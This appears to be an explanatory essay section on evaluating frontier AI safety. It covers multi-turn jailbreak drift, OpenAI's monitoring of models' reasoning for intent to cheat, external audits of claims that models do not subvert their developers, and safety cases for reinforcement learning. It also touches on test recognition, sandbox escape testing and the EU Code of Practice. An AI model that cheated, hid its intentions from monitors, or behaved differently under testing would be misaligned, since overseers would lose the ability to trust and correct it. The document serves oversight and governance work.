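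Conversations also have states. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a paper Anthropic published in November 2026 argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave as an exchange develops. A model might refuse a request at first but comply after the user gradually changes the context.

OpenAI now divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain how the model behaves. It also keeps frontier training off the live internet. Once the model has broader access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls on the wider system. It monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and most other internal and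 external settings.

Monitoring can catch failures in modes nobody thought to test. But the evidence comes after exposure has begun, so monitoring suits harms that somebody can stop or reverse. It also requires observable signs of failure, so OpenAI measures how reliably its monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model scores worse if its reasoning omits its intention to cheat.

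Outside assessors will check part of this. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
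- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims draw on different stages, so together they are better evidence than repeated tests in one setting. They also depend on one another, because a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if the monitors could not have detected an attempt. In thezvi's view, the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

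The remaining source is data from earlier incidents, which AISI said helped it assess Astra. It thought this method could be expanded considerably. It also acknowledged that a full assessment has to find failures no earlier model has shown, and called how to do this an urgent and open technical question. Nuclear analysts have the same difficulty with the unknown part of completeness uncertainty.

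### Safety cases for training

A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence. An inability argument may be one branch of the case and a monitoring result another. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the safety case's claim to a given deployment context, so a reader can check whether a new use falls outside that context.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes extending the idea to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

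The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines. Developers would clean up training tasks that reward cheating and use partly trained models to attack the sandboxes meant to hold them. They would keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity and set up alerts that can pause a run automatically. They would also track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them and still have no argument about internal or public deployment. By November, OpenAI had reported that its new processes included safety cases.

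The guidelines include an item on whether the account of remaining risks is complete. The commentator thezvi supports the proposal but still worries about relying on lists of risks, and doubts that carrying out every item would make a sufficient case for a very advanced system. He would also count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. The nuclear evidence seems to support this, since analysts learned a good deal from the shutdown events at Vogtle and Wolf Creek even though neither harmed anyone.

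### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for both severe tests and realistic tests. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation and adversarial testing.

Under the code, signatories should use state-of-the-art methods to minimise under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers. This includes adjusting the computing budget, scaffolding and tools, and fine-tuning where appropriate. Their elicitation should match both the effort of people who might misuse the model and the expected context of use, for example by giving the model equivalent tools. Evaluators should have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers should also collect evidence after release.

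It doesn't require a separate test for every operating state, and the word "expected" still allows the omissions described in earlier sections. For example, a developer that had not expected its evaluation network to be open to the internet would not have tested for that.

OpenAI's governance framework is the company's public summary of how it applies the code. It covers models deployed externally and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight. It would cover a break-in during an evaluation, like the one at Hugging Face, only if the company counts evaluation as internal use, although its separate Preparedness Framework may go further. The governance framework does require OpenAI to record foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might stop holding. Those conditions are much like an expiry date, which AISI's old judgement about internet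 access lacked.

### Cost, speed and false precision

Covering more states costs more. A typical Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000. Running 3,000 for each of the 36 grouped states from the previous section, for one stage, would take 108,000 runs and cost about $18 million. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors, and it reports that stricter security has caused significant costs and delays to its research.

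Few tests are as long as Zero Energy, however, and few states need 3,000 runs. Developers can forbid some states and bound others, as plant owners do. They can also focus testing where it is most informative. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. Developers could use a coarse first ranking, like the one the nuclear panel made for shutdown states, to decide where to begin, but they would have to include how often each state occurs, which that panel's scores left out.

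The objection about speed is harder to answer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the same month, and had GPT-6.2 Astra under test by December. A six-month assessment would describe a model that customers have already replaced. Developers can reuse their analysis of barriers and permissions, but they must repeat the behavioural tests.

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and has since left the company, rejects the pace at which AI companies work. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his argument that they need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and it has accepted that its new requirements slow releases. A single company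 can slow down more easily when its rivals do the same.

The last objection is that numbers for AI risk look more exact than they are. Readers may compare an AI failure rate of 0.03% with a reactor's core damage frequency, even though the sample used to estimate the AI failure rate may be neither independent nor representative. One response is to use broad bands instead of precise probabilities, as Wisakanto and colleagues do.

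A developer who reports "no failures observed" without numbers still gives readers an impression of the failure rate, but not the information they need to judge it. In the invented example, the report was misleading because it omitted the number of overnight runs, which was only ten. Reporting the number of runs in each state, with an upper limit on each state's failure rate, would show readers that the sample provides almost no evidence about overnight operation.
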